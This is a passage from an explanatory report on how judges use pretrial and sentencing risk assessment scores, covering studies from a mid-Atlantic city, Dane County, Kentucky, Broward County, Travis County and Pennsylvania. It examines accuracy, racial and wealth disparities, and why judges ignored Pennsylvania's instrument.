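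3. If no judge releases everyone, draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if judges who release 80 percent of the group have a misconduct rate of 12 percent, and judges who release 90 percent have a rate of 13 percent, the line reaches 14 percent.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores. The results show what the instrument's misconduct rate would be at any release rate from just under 70 percent to 100 percent.
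5. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the instrument's at the same release rate. Then adjust for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

Without the comparison across judges, the researchers could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the instrument. That range comes from assuming the best and worst possible behavior by detained defendants if released.

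### Nine judges in ten did worse

About 15.9 percent of the defendants the judges released committed misconduct. If the judges had followed the instrument's ranking while releasing defendants at the same rates, that figure would have been 2.4 percentage points lower on average, a reduction of roughly 15 percent. A more complex machine-learning model, built from the same facts as the instrument, would have lowered it by only another 0.4 points.

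The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a rule that releases defendants at random. The table shows how both findings change under other assumptions.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the instrument | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
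| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

A large majority of judges did worse than the instrument in every version of the analysis. The comparison with random release is much less certain. Even in the main version, the margin of error for the share of judges who did worse than random release runs from about 41 to 97 percent, and when only missed court dates are counted, most judges did better than random release.

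That comparison depends on what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released everyone, which nobody observed. Extending the line gives an estimate of 14.7 percent, below the 15.9 percent among the people judges released. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so judges would have been jailing people who were safer on average than those they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about two points. If the true rate were 16.7 percent, about 20 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges as a group would have done better than chance.

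The researchers conclude that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it had under the judges. Their estimates support this, but the rate counts only released defendants. Incidents would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested, because more people would be free to miss court or commit crimes. The city would have to weigh those two extra incidents against 17 fewer people in jail.

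### What the better judges did differently

The results for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent with confidence. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group if the judge was at least 90 percent likely to have done worse than the instrument. The remaining judges formed the better group, which handled about a fifth of the cases. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the instrument's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

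Because the researchers sorted judges by their results, some of this gap would appear by chance even if the judges were equally good. To check for this, the researchers also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated rate was 1 point worse than the instrument's in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. Luck alone would not produce that pattern, so some judges seem to be consistently better than others.

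The better judges overrode the recommendation about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the characteristics together.

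The researchers next examined private information, their term for anything the judge knows that the instrument does not use. For the better judges and the weaker judges separately, they trained a model to imitate the group's release decisions from the instrument's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the instrument. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

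A model trained to predict a judge's decisions can make better decisions than the judge because it follows her usual pattern without her exceptions. If most of those exceptions are mistakes, removing them improves the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier result of the same kind, in which a model trained this way reduced crime more than the judges did.

Differences in how judges weighed information about defendants may help explain why some did better than others. Among defendants with the same risk score and similar records, weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, while better judges were 3 points less likely. The researchers found that such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. Weaker judges also gave less weight to a violent charge involving an adult, which was a better predictor.

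These differences explain little of the gap. The researchers could attribute only about 1 point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point disadvantage, and almost none of the better judges' advantage, to predictable uses of the information the researchers had coded. This is puzzling because judges mostly decided from the same reports. The better judges may have noticed details in the charges that the researchers did not code. But the evidence that they used private information well comes mainly from ruling out other explanations, so nobody can yet say what they knew or teach it to other judges.

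Release conditions may also explain the better judges' results. Among defendants with the same risk score, these judges were 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges could have had better results without being better at predicting who was risky. The study's method cannot separate the effect of choosing whom to release from the effect of helping defendants after release.

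Twenty-eight judges also replied to a survey about what they considered when deciding on money bail. The better judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less likely to give weight to demographics. Both differences are only about as large as the margin of error, and a judge's account of her own reasons may be wrong.

### After another defendant's violent arrest

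Some information that affects a judge is unrelated to the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony, such as homicide or rape, while awaiting trial on another charge. That judge was usually not the one who had released the person.

Over the next four shifts, judges released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the better judges' release rate barely changed. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate about 12 points below normal two shifts after the event. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

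The extra detentions fell mostly on people whom the instrument recommended releasing. If the violent case had taught judges something useful about risk, the misconduct rate among the people they still released should have fallen. It barely changed, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement of several percentage points. The quick return to normal is also hard to explain as learning, because a judge who had learned something lasting about defendants would still have known it a week later.

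After these events, judges overrode more recommendations to release for a few shifts, although the instrument's scores and recommendations did not change. An annual override rate would hide this increase, even though it mattered a great deal to low-risk defendants who came before weaker judges during those shifts.

### Before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also asked whether public scrutiny makes judges use risk scores more effectively. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), they compared bail judges who faced a competitive partisan election with judges who did not. Just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

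The study covers 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Of its 55 judges, 17 were up for reelection in 2017. Angelova and colleagues report that these 17 and the other judges saw similar defendants and had the same override rate, 23 percent, over the whole period. The election's effect shows up only in comparisons of the two groups over time.

Judges overrode recommendations less often just before an election, although their legal power to do so had not changed. That is when a judge has the most to lose if a defendant released against a recommendation commits a crime. This fits Albright's account that recommendations protect judges from blame, except that here the safe choice for the judge was detention.

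It is still unclear how much the recommendation contributed. A judge worried about voters might detain more people with long records even if nobody had scored them. To isolate the recommendation's influence, researchers would need to test whether the same election affected high-risk defendants less when judges received no recommendation.

The violent arrests and the election both pushed judges toward detention. After the arrests, judges overrode more recommendations to release, so their agreement with the instrument fell. Before the election, they followed more recommendations to detain, so agreement rose. Judges may just have been more afraid of releasing the wrong person in both periods, but a court that tracked only its agreement rate could conclude that they had trusted the instrument less in one and more in the other.

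Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny through elections will not make judges use the instrument more effectively. Misconduct did not clearly change, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because even a large increase in detention would have had a small effect. The instrument recommended detention in 20 percent of these cases. If the release rate for those defendants fell by 10 percentage points, judges would detain two more people for every 100 arrested. In the earlier study, 29 percent of the high-risk defendants whom judges released committed misconduct. Detaining two more would therefore prevent about 0.6 incidents per 100 arrests, which would be hard to detect.

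This does not settle whether a court should want that result. At the same rate, about seven in ten of the extra people jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

### Why the Dane County result was different

In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner set, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city the instrument would have done better than most judges. These results conflict less than they seem to because the two studies held different things constant.

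Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the instrument at the same release rate, which tests how well the instrument ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioner's decisions with the recommendations of the county's framework, which tests the ranking and the cutoff together. An accurate ranking can fail the second test if the cutoff is too strict.

Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. To keep the example simple, suppose also that nobody can pay cash bail.

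| Who decides | Needless cash bail | Release, then misconduct | Total errors | Misconduct rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, cash bail for 25 people | 18 | 13 | 31 | 17% |
| Score, cash bail for 25 people | 16 | 11 | 27 | 15% |
| Score with a stricter cutoff, cash bail for 40 people | 28 | 8 | 36 | 13% |

The score ranks defendants better than the judge does, so following it produces fewer errors when each approach results in cash bail for 25 people. With the stricter cutoff, following the same score produces more errors than the judge makes. The mid-Atlantic method would compare the first two rows, and the Dane County method would compare the first and third.

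Dane County's framework was usually stricter than the commissioner when the two disagreed. The mid-Atlantic instrument was about as lenient as the judges, recommending release for 84.5 percent of defendants when 83 percent were actually released. If errors are counted as they were in Dane County, the study's estimates imply that following the instrument's recommendations would have led to about 12 needless detentions and 12 releases ending in misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with about 16 and 13 under the judges. The instrument would have done better than the judges by either method of counting errors, so the choice of method cannot explain the whole difference between the two places.

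Some of the difference between the two places may come from their instruments. The mid-Atlantic city built its own and updated it several times as its defendants changed, while Dane County used a national one, the PSA. The city's scores predicted misconduct among released defendants nearly as well as a machine-learning model did, but the PSA may have only weakly distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County.

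The hearings also differed. Dane County's commissioner heard from both sides, and so had more chances than the mid-Atlantic judges to learn something the score left out.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner in the Dane County trial, may also have been unusually good. In the mid-Atlantic city, about one in ten judges did better than the instrument. The trial's finding about the PSA alone could therefore be wrong for many judges other than him.

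The two studies also treat money bail differently. In the Dane County study, requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble counts as an error, even if the person pays right away. The mid-Atlantic study counts a person who pays as released, so it does not treat the bail as an error. A formula that often recommends cash bail therefore looks worse under the Dane County definition, while the mid-Atlantic definition leaves out the cost to people who pay.

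The choice of outcome can matter even more. The Intercept reported that in Cook County, Illinois, 99 percent of defendants released before trial despite a high-risk PSA rating were not charged with a new violent crime. If a court cared only about violent crime, detaining all of them would have been a mistake in 99 percent of cases. Also counting missed court dates and minor arrests would make many more of those detentions look correct.

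Finally, the Dane County results depend less on assumptions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' best and worst cases often left open which side did better. Angelova and colleagues reached firmer conclusions by extending their line. In one check, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best and worst cases beyond that. Between 87 and 90 percent of judges still did worse than the instrument, so that finding does not depend heavily on the last stretch of the line.

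Comparing the PSA with the commissioner at equal rates of cash bail would help explain the Dane County result. Researchers could rank the defendants in the trial by PSA score, set cash bail for the same number as the commissioner did, and calculate the range of possible errors. If the PSA still did worse, its ranking of defendants would be the problem. If it did better, the county could keep the scores and choose a more lenient cutoff.

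## Same score, different response: defendants' race and wealth

Kentucky recommended release without money bail for all defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but white defendants gained about twice as much from the recommendation as Black defendants. Most of that difference seems to come from judges in different counties responding differently. It is less clear whether individual judges also responded differently to Black and white defendants.

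### Black and white defendants in Kentucky

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined 383,080 first bail decisions for men, made by 563 Kentucky judges between July 2009 and June 2013. After House Bill 463 introduced the recommendation in June 2011, judges overrode it more often for Black men than for white men at the same risk level. Differences in charges and criminal records explained little of the change.

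A risk level covers a wide range of scores, however. Moderate risk ran from 6 to 13 points, so judges may have been stricter with Black defendants at that level because those defendants had higher scores. In the March 2024 version of her study of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants with the same score. White defendants were consistently more likely than Black defendants to be released without money bail at scores that carried the recommendation. At scores of 14 and above, where the state made no recommendation, judges treated the two groups about the same.

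| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Increase after the law, relative to high-risk defendants | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |

The two increases differ by about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The data support a gap, but its size is quite uncertain.

Black defendants also had higher scores, averaging 6.4 points compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had felony convictions, violent convictions and missed court dates. Fewer of them qualified for the recommendation as a result. Albright calculates that if judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 percentage points, so the scores alone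 account for about a third of it.

### Unequal treatment or different judges?

A statewide gap can appear even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural judge follows recommendations to release in 50 percent of cases and a city judge does so in 30 percent, whatever the defendant's race. If a larger share of the city judge's defendants are Black, Black defendants recommended for release will be released less often across the two courts than white defendants with the same recommendation.

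| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| City judge | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Both judges | 46 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from where the defendants live. The racial makeup of defendants also varies across Kentucky's counties, though less extremely. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent.

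To measure how much of the real gap arose this way, Albright adjusted for each judge's response to the law, in effect comparing Black and white defendants who came before the same judge. The 8-point gap shrank by 75 percent, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for counties instead of judges gave similar results.

Stevenson had reached the same conclusion in 2018, measuring release from jail rather than release without money bail. According to Albright's summary of Stevenson's findings, judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Once Stevenson allowed each circuit court to change in its own way over time, she found no remaining effect of the law on racial disparities.

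In Albright's 2019 study, differences between judges explained most of the new racial gap among low-risk men. Among moderate-risk men, a gap remained even when she compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That is plausible, but bail records include only what judges decided, not how they understood the label.

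The 2019 and 2024 results may not conflict. The later analysis combined low- and moderate-risk defendants, which could hide a gap found only in the moderate group. It also had less than three months of data from before the law. If the margin of error on the remaining 2 points is as wide as that on the original 8, individual judges could still have treated the two groups substantially differently.

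The 2019 analysis compares moderate-risk men before and after the law, but the two groups are not quite alike. Most of the data from before the law came from an older version of the checklist, which had different weights and labeled defendants high risk from 13 points instead of 14.

If judges did treat moderate-risk Black defendants more harshly, part of the reason may be that the "moderate" label covers a range of scores. Albright cites a theory by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) that simplified predictions give people an incentive to consider group membership. Kentucky judges heard the label but not the number of points. A judge who believed that Black defendants labeled moderate tended to have more points could use race to guess the number. Telling judges the exact score would remove that incentive, but it would not remove any prejudice.

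Judges who decided by telephone may have inferred race from a name, the police account or an earlier case, but they had less direct information about it than judges in a courtroom.

In the Dane County trial, providing the PSA score had no significant effect on racial fairness. Differences between judges could not have mattered much in this trial. The result is some evidence that a score need not widen racial gaps, but it comes from one person's decisions in one county.

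Neither of Albright's findings on race is in a published article. Her CV lists the 2019 paper as a "resting paper," and the April 2025 revision of her study of recommendations leaves race out of its abstract, introduction and conclusion. The county explanation has more support, because Stevenson also found it in a separate, published study of the same law.

### Why some counties responded less

Albright compared 114 judges who had each made at least 50 bail decisions before the law and 50 after it. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller for each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of the judge's defendants. By that estimate, a judge in a county where 30 percent of defendants are Black would respond about 10 points less than one in a county where 5 percent are, which is a large difference given that the recommendation's overall effect was about 15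 points.

She considered several explanations, including that judges in larger counties might have more experience and be less inclined to change their habits, or that they might have seen more released defendants miss court. For 94 of the judges, she collected information on experience, race, gender and elections, as well as local crime rates and how often defendants had missed court or been rearrested before the law. None of these factors explained the pattern. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural, which she defined as having fewer than 50,000 people.

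The data therefore cannot separate the effect of a county's racial makeup from the effect of its being urban. City judges may have heavier caseloads, get more press attention or face prosecutors who push harder for money bail, and any of these could weaken the recommendation's influence.

Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to give them less political cover. She cites Feigenberg and Miller (2021), who found that punishment in courts in the American South was harshest where about 40 percent of defendants were Black. If she is right, race would affect bail decisions even in a court where the judge treated every defendant alike. For example, a judge might be less willing to release any defendant, white or Black, without money bail because local voters associate crime with Black people.

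What Kentucky could do about the gap also depends on the explanation. Training judges to recognize their own bias would help if they treat Black and white defendants differently. It would do little if judges in some counties rarely follow the recommendation for anyone. The state would then need to persuade those judges to follow it more often, which would help their white defendants too.

### COMPAS in Broward County

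COMPAS, the instrument in *Loomis*, also sorts defendants into risk levels. In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School studied its use in Broward County, Florida, by applying regression discontinuity at the cutoffs between levels. According to Albright, the study showed that crossing a cutoff changed what happened in defendants' cases. She also cites it as evidence that jailing defendants before trial affects their chance of conviction.

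Crossing a cutoff affects judges' decisions, which is a reason to doubt that COMPAS only confirms what a judge already knows, as Judge Horne said it had in Loomis's case. But Horne was sentencing a man with a long record, and a risk label may matter less in such a case than in a quick decision about bail.

To test whether judges give the label different weight for Black and white defendants, researchers have to compare how much decisions change at the cutoff in each group, because a change across all defendants doesn't show a difference between groups. Even a larger change for Black defendants could have more than one cause. Judges might distrust Black defendants who are labeled higher risk, or more of the Black defendants near the cutoff might have cases that could be decided either way.

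Another study of Broward County, *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, used more than ten thousand court records to compare sentencing before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People rated low-risk were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people rated high-risk were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap widened because Black defendants had higher scores.

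A risk score can widen the racial gap in confinement even if judges give each score the same weight for everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants are low-risk, and the rest are high-risk. Before the county adopts a score, judges confine 20 percent of low-risk defendants and 40 percent of high-risk defendants. With the score, they confine 10 percent and 45 percent. The share confined falls from 28 to 24 percent among white defendants but only from 32 to 31 percent among Black defendants, so the gap grows from 4 to 7 percentage points.

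| | White defendants confined | Black defendants confined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 28 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 4 |
| With the score | 24 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 7 |

Both groups are better off than before, but the white group gains more. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one cares more about how many people are confined or about the gap between the groups.

Bahl and colleagues had no random assignment, so they used a diagram of which facts they thought affected which others to decide which differences to adjust for. If the diagram left out something else that changed in Broward County at about the same time, they could have mistaken that change's effect for the effect of COMPAS. They describe their results as potential associations.

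### The same drug case with a poor or an affluent defendant

Court records rarely contain two defendants who differ only in wealth, but an experiment can create them. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience and randomly assigned each judge one of four versions of a drug case. Each judge chose probation, jail or prison.

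Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reproduces much of the article. The researchers chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, and wrote four versions of it. In two, the defendant was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. For each defendant, one version included risk assessment information that put him at medium risk.

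| Chance of jail or prison | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Wealthier defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient toward the laborer than the technician when they had no risk information, but the information reversed this. The changes for the two defendants almost exactly canceled out, so the average rate was about 53 percent either way.

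With about 85 judges in each group, a simple calculation gives each 15-point change a margin of error of about 15 points, so neither is very strong evidence by itself. The evidence for the reversal is stronger because the two changes differ by 30.5 points, with a margin of error of about 21. The reversal also remained when the researchers adjusted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

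Skeem and colleagues explain the result by the two purposes of a sentence, which are to punish according to blame and to prevent further crime. Poverty can make someone seem less to blame, because hardship may be partly responsible for the crime, but also more likely to offend again. In a survey they cite, eight in ten judges thought that both blame and risk should count at sentencing. The risk information may have led judges to focus on risk, so that the laborer's poverty counted against him instead of in his favor.

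The researchers had tentatively expected wealth to affect sentences by the same amount with and without risk information, and they developed the explanation after seeing the results. The experiment did not measure how much judges blamed the defendant or how risky they thought he was. Asking judges to rate both in a new experiment would test the explanation directly.

Even so, this is stronger evidence about judges than the experiments on the *Loomis* warning, which used members of the public. It shows that identical risk information can push judges' decisions in opposite directions depending on the defendant's wealth, but not how often this happens in court. Skeem and colleagues say that their experiment may exaggerate the effect, since judges in court have fuller files, meet the defendant and hear from lawyers. The result may not apply to other crimes, to low-risk defendants or to cases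 where the judge has less discretion. The experiment also did not directly test the effect of race, because it varied only wealth and the risk information.

The researchers suggest guidelines or training to make judges aware of their own biases. General warnings rarely changed laypeople's decisions in the *Loomis* experiments, so such training would need to be tested separately. The researchers also think a score may affect judges who explicitly reject it. If so, statements like Judge Horne's are even weaker evidence.

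### Changing a prediction and changing its weight

A score can change how risky a decision-maker thinks a defendant is, or how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Ben Green and Yiling Chen have studied both effects in experiments with laypeople. Albright cites their 2019 experiment and one by Skeem and colleagues as evidence that people may draw different conclusions from the same score for defendants of different races. In 2021, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk assessment can also change how heavily people weigh risk against other aims.

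A change in how people weigh risk can widen a racial gap even if they apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 40 percent, but seeing scores makes her more cautious and she lowers her limit to 30 percent. Of 100 white defendants, 10 are above the old limit and another 10 are between the two limits, so the number she detains rises from 10 to 20. Of 100 Black defendants, 15 are above the old limit and another 20 are between the two, so the number rises from 15 to 35. The gap grows from 5 to 15, although her estimate of each person's risk has not changed.

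Laypeople's responses are only indirect evidence about judges, who have legal duties and habits formed over many cases. But experiments let researchers ask participants for both a risk estimate and a decision, and so find out which one the score changed. Bail records contain only the decision, so Kentucky's data cannot show whether judges misjudged Black defendants' risk or were less willing to accept the same risk from them.

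### Poorer defendants and bail

A risk score can also help poorer defendants. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases in Travis County, Texas, from just before and just after the county introduced scores. An earlier version reports that the scores increased release without money bail by 4.5 to 7.5 percent and reduced detention before trial by 7 to 10 percent. Low-income defendants accounted for most of the effect.

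Risk scores can help poor defendants at the bail stage by leading judges to replace money bail with release on a promise to return. This frees poor defendants, while wealthier ones only save money. Skeem and colleagues' drug case had no equivalent. They also held the risk information constant and changed the defendant's wealth, whereas defendants in Travis County had whatever scores their records produced. Poor defendants there could have gained more from the scores overall even if judges gave a low score less weight for a poor defendant than for a wealthy one.

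Poverty can also raise a score. On Kentucky's 2011 checklist, a defendant with no verified address and no verified income got 3 points, which could move someone from low to moderate risk or from moderate to high. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, an organization that helps defendants get out of jail, told The Intercept that her homeless clients returned to court when the organization helped them. A judge who knows a defendant has such help has good reason to treat the score differently from the same score for someone without it. Override rates broken down by income would not show whether a judge had this reason or simply trusted some defendants more than others.

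## Pennsylvania: a sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, in force since July 2020, seems to have changed almost no decisions, whereas scores or recommendations changed at least some in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County. After years of objections, the state decided not to show judges the score. The form judges receive only suggests getting more information about some defendants, and few of the judges interviewed paid attention to that suggestion.

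### Ten years and five proposals

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing, which writes the sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. The prison population was rising, and lawmakers wanted judges to use alternatives to prison for people who posed little threat, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The law allowed judges to use the instrument to estimate a defendant's risk, decide whether the defendant needed a fuller assessment, or find candidates for an alternative to prison.

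The commission published its first proposal in April 2015 and its fifth in July 2019. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) counts more than 100 public testimonies from 2017 to 2019, which were overwhelmingly negative. Critics argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias in the criminal justice system. Probation officers called it "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources." *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) also describes objections about gender discrimination and due process.

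The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing left out race, along with county, which many critics saw as a stand-in for race. It made the instrument predict new convictions instead of new arrests, since arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. It kept gender, which adds one point for men. The commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) reports that dropping gender would cut the share of women rated low-risk from 30.5 to 17.3 percent and leave men's ratings unchanged.

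A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the fourth proposal. They found that 48 percent of the people the tool rated high-risk did not reoffend, while 16 percent of those it rated low-risk did. The students recommended using the tool only to identify low-risk people. The commission replied that the tool had correctly identified 77 percent of the people who reoffended.

That 77 percent figure comes from splitting offenders into two nearly equal groups, low-risk and high-risk. The adopted version rates only about 4 percent of offenders high-risk, while about a third of offenders reoffend. Even if everyone rated high-risk reoffended, they would make up only about one in eight reoffenders (4 ÷ 33 = 0.12).

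The high-risk group was small because the commission accepted the students' advice, given in their review, to start the category at 12 points. The commission had planned to start it at 10, which would have included about 16 percent of offenders. It also dropped a separate scale for crimes against people because too many of the scale's predictions were wrong.

### What reaches the judge

The commission's software calculates the score from age, gender, prior and current convictions, and any juvenile record. A person under 21 gets 5 points for age, and a person over 49 gets none. The table lists the cutoffs and shares from the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* alongside what appears on the judge's form.

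| Score | Category | Share of offenders | Notation on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low risk | 18% | "Additional Information Recommended" |
| 5–11 | Typical risk | 78% | No recommendation |
| 12–18 | High risk | 4% | "Additional Information Recommended" |

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* prohibits the form from showing the risk category. Earlier proposals would have given judges a summary of the defendant's risk factors, the category and the reoffending rate at each score. Pennsylvania withholds the score even though it publishes the formula. In Wisconsin, judges see a COMPAS score but cannot learn how it is calculated.

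The idea of hiding the score came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association. Its House of Delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the instrument, but suggested that it could be useful if county probation offices prepared presentence reports on their own initiative and the judge was not told the risk result. The commission agreed to hide the result but let judges decide whether to order a report. Judges therefore lost the risk information without automatically getting a report in its place.

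The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require judges to consider the additional information if they receive it, and to record on the form whether they received and considered it. But the recommendation to obtain the information is advisory. The commission also "expressly disavows" using the instrument to increase punishment.

The instrument can therefore affect a sentence only if the notation leads the judge to order a report and the report changes the judge's mind. If the notation prompted an extra report in 20 of 100 cases, and one in ten of those reports changed the sentence, two of the 100 sentences would change.

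The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* objects that the instrument still tells judges the defendant's risk classification. This is partly right, since a form without the notation means typical risk. A form with it could mean either low or high risk, though the defendant's age and record often show which. One judge told Pruss that the notation might raise concern about how dangerous a defendant was. A judge who always took it as a sign of danger would usually be wrong, because about four in five of the people who get the notation are low-risk (18 ÷ 22 = 0.82).

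### Fifteen judges in five counties

The commission voted 7 to 2 to approve the instrument in September 2019. To find out what judges did with it, Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers, and four current or former commission staff. Her abstract gives a total of 23 people, but these figures add up to 22. The judges worked in Philadelphia, Allegheny, Dauphin, Delaware and York Counties. The median interview with a judge lasted 50 minutes. Pruss also visited the courthouses in Philadelphia and Allegheny County and studied public testimony and recordings of the commission's meetings.

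Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview. Thirteen misunderstood the tool in some way, for example by thinking it showed them a score.

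Pruss approached 86 judges, and 83 percent of them did not take part. The sample probably overstates how much judges used the tool, because judges who agree to an interview about risk assessment probably know more about it than most, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool. The sample is less reliable for estimating how common each reason for ignoring the tool was, since the judges who did not take part may have had different reasons.

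Pruss has campaigned against this kind of technology, and she paid two people from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community organization, to help develop her questions. That could have affected which criticisms the judges discussed, but it is unlikely to explain why so many of them could not find the recommendation on a form they routinely handled.

### Was it distrust?

Researchers call reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice "algorithm aversion" and usually attribute it to a lack of confidence in the algorithm. Pruss heard many such doubts from judges, one of whom said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity. Others feared racial bias or thought that experienced judges could do better without it.

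But she found that distrust did not adequately explain why judges ignored the tool. Most first said it was no use to them, and raised these doubts later, when she asked about their concerns. A small majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the system. More than half wanted different information at sentencing, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

Her best evidence is that only one of the four judges who strongly supported risk assessment regularly consulted the state's tool. One of the four, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred a more detailed instrument that the county's probation department already used.

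The order in which the other judges gave their reasons is weaker evidence, because a judge may call a tool unhelpful first if that is easier to tell a researcher than admitting to a dislike of computers. Some of these judges might well have distrusted a score if the form had shown one. Pruss's interviews explain why judges ignored a notation with little content, but they don't show how those judges would respond to a number or a recommended sentence.

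The public also distrusted the tool and objected to it before it reached any judge. In response, the commission removed the risk information, which left judges little reason to look at the tool.

### Habits, thin reports and a missed training

Pruss attributes judges' disregard of the tool mainly to how the courts and the commission worked. The tool was supposed to change how often judges ordered presentence reports, but they had settled habits and none wanted to change them. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in more serious cases, and others almost never.

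Agreement rates would be especially misleading here because judges can comply with the notation or override it without being influenced by it. A judge who always orders a report will comply every time the notation appears, and one who never orders a report will always override it.

Nearly half of the judges also found the reports unhelpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the reports contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. Judges said the reports rarely affected their sentences. So even if the notation had persuaded judges to order more reports, it might not have changed many sentences.

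A report can take 60 days or longer to prepare, so a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence could wait that long in jail for a document meant to identify people who don't need to be there. One judge refused to keep defendants in jail for eight more weeks on a computer program's advice. The delay would have been a good reason to ignore the notation even if that judge fully accepted the prediction.

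Probation departments also had little reason to encourage more requests, because the state gave them no extra money to prepare reports. In 2019, the commission estimated that the instrument would recommend assessments in about 9,750 cases a year. Only about 1,000 of those cases had been ending in state prison. One probation officer told Pruss that the department had feared it would get a large number of requests, but it never did.

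The commission planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Training may not have worked well anyway. One judge mentioned during a video interview that they were attending an online course for judges at the same time.

Better training would have made more judges aware of the tool, but it would not have shortened the wait for reports or added more useful information to them. Even the two judges who regularly consulted the tool could not recall it making a difference.

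### The official figures

The commission's initial analysis, from 2021, supports what the judges told Pruss. She reports that it found no change in how often judges ordered presentence reports and no effect on sentencing.

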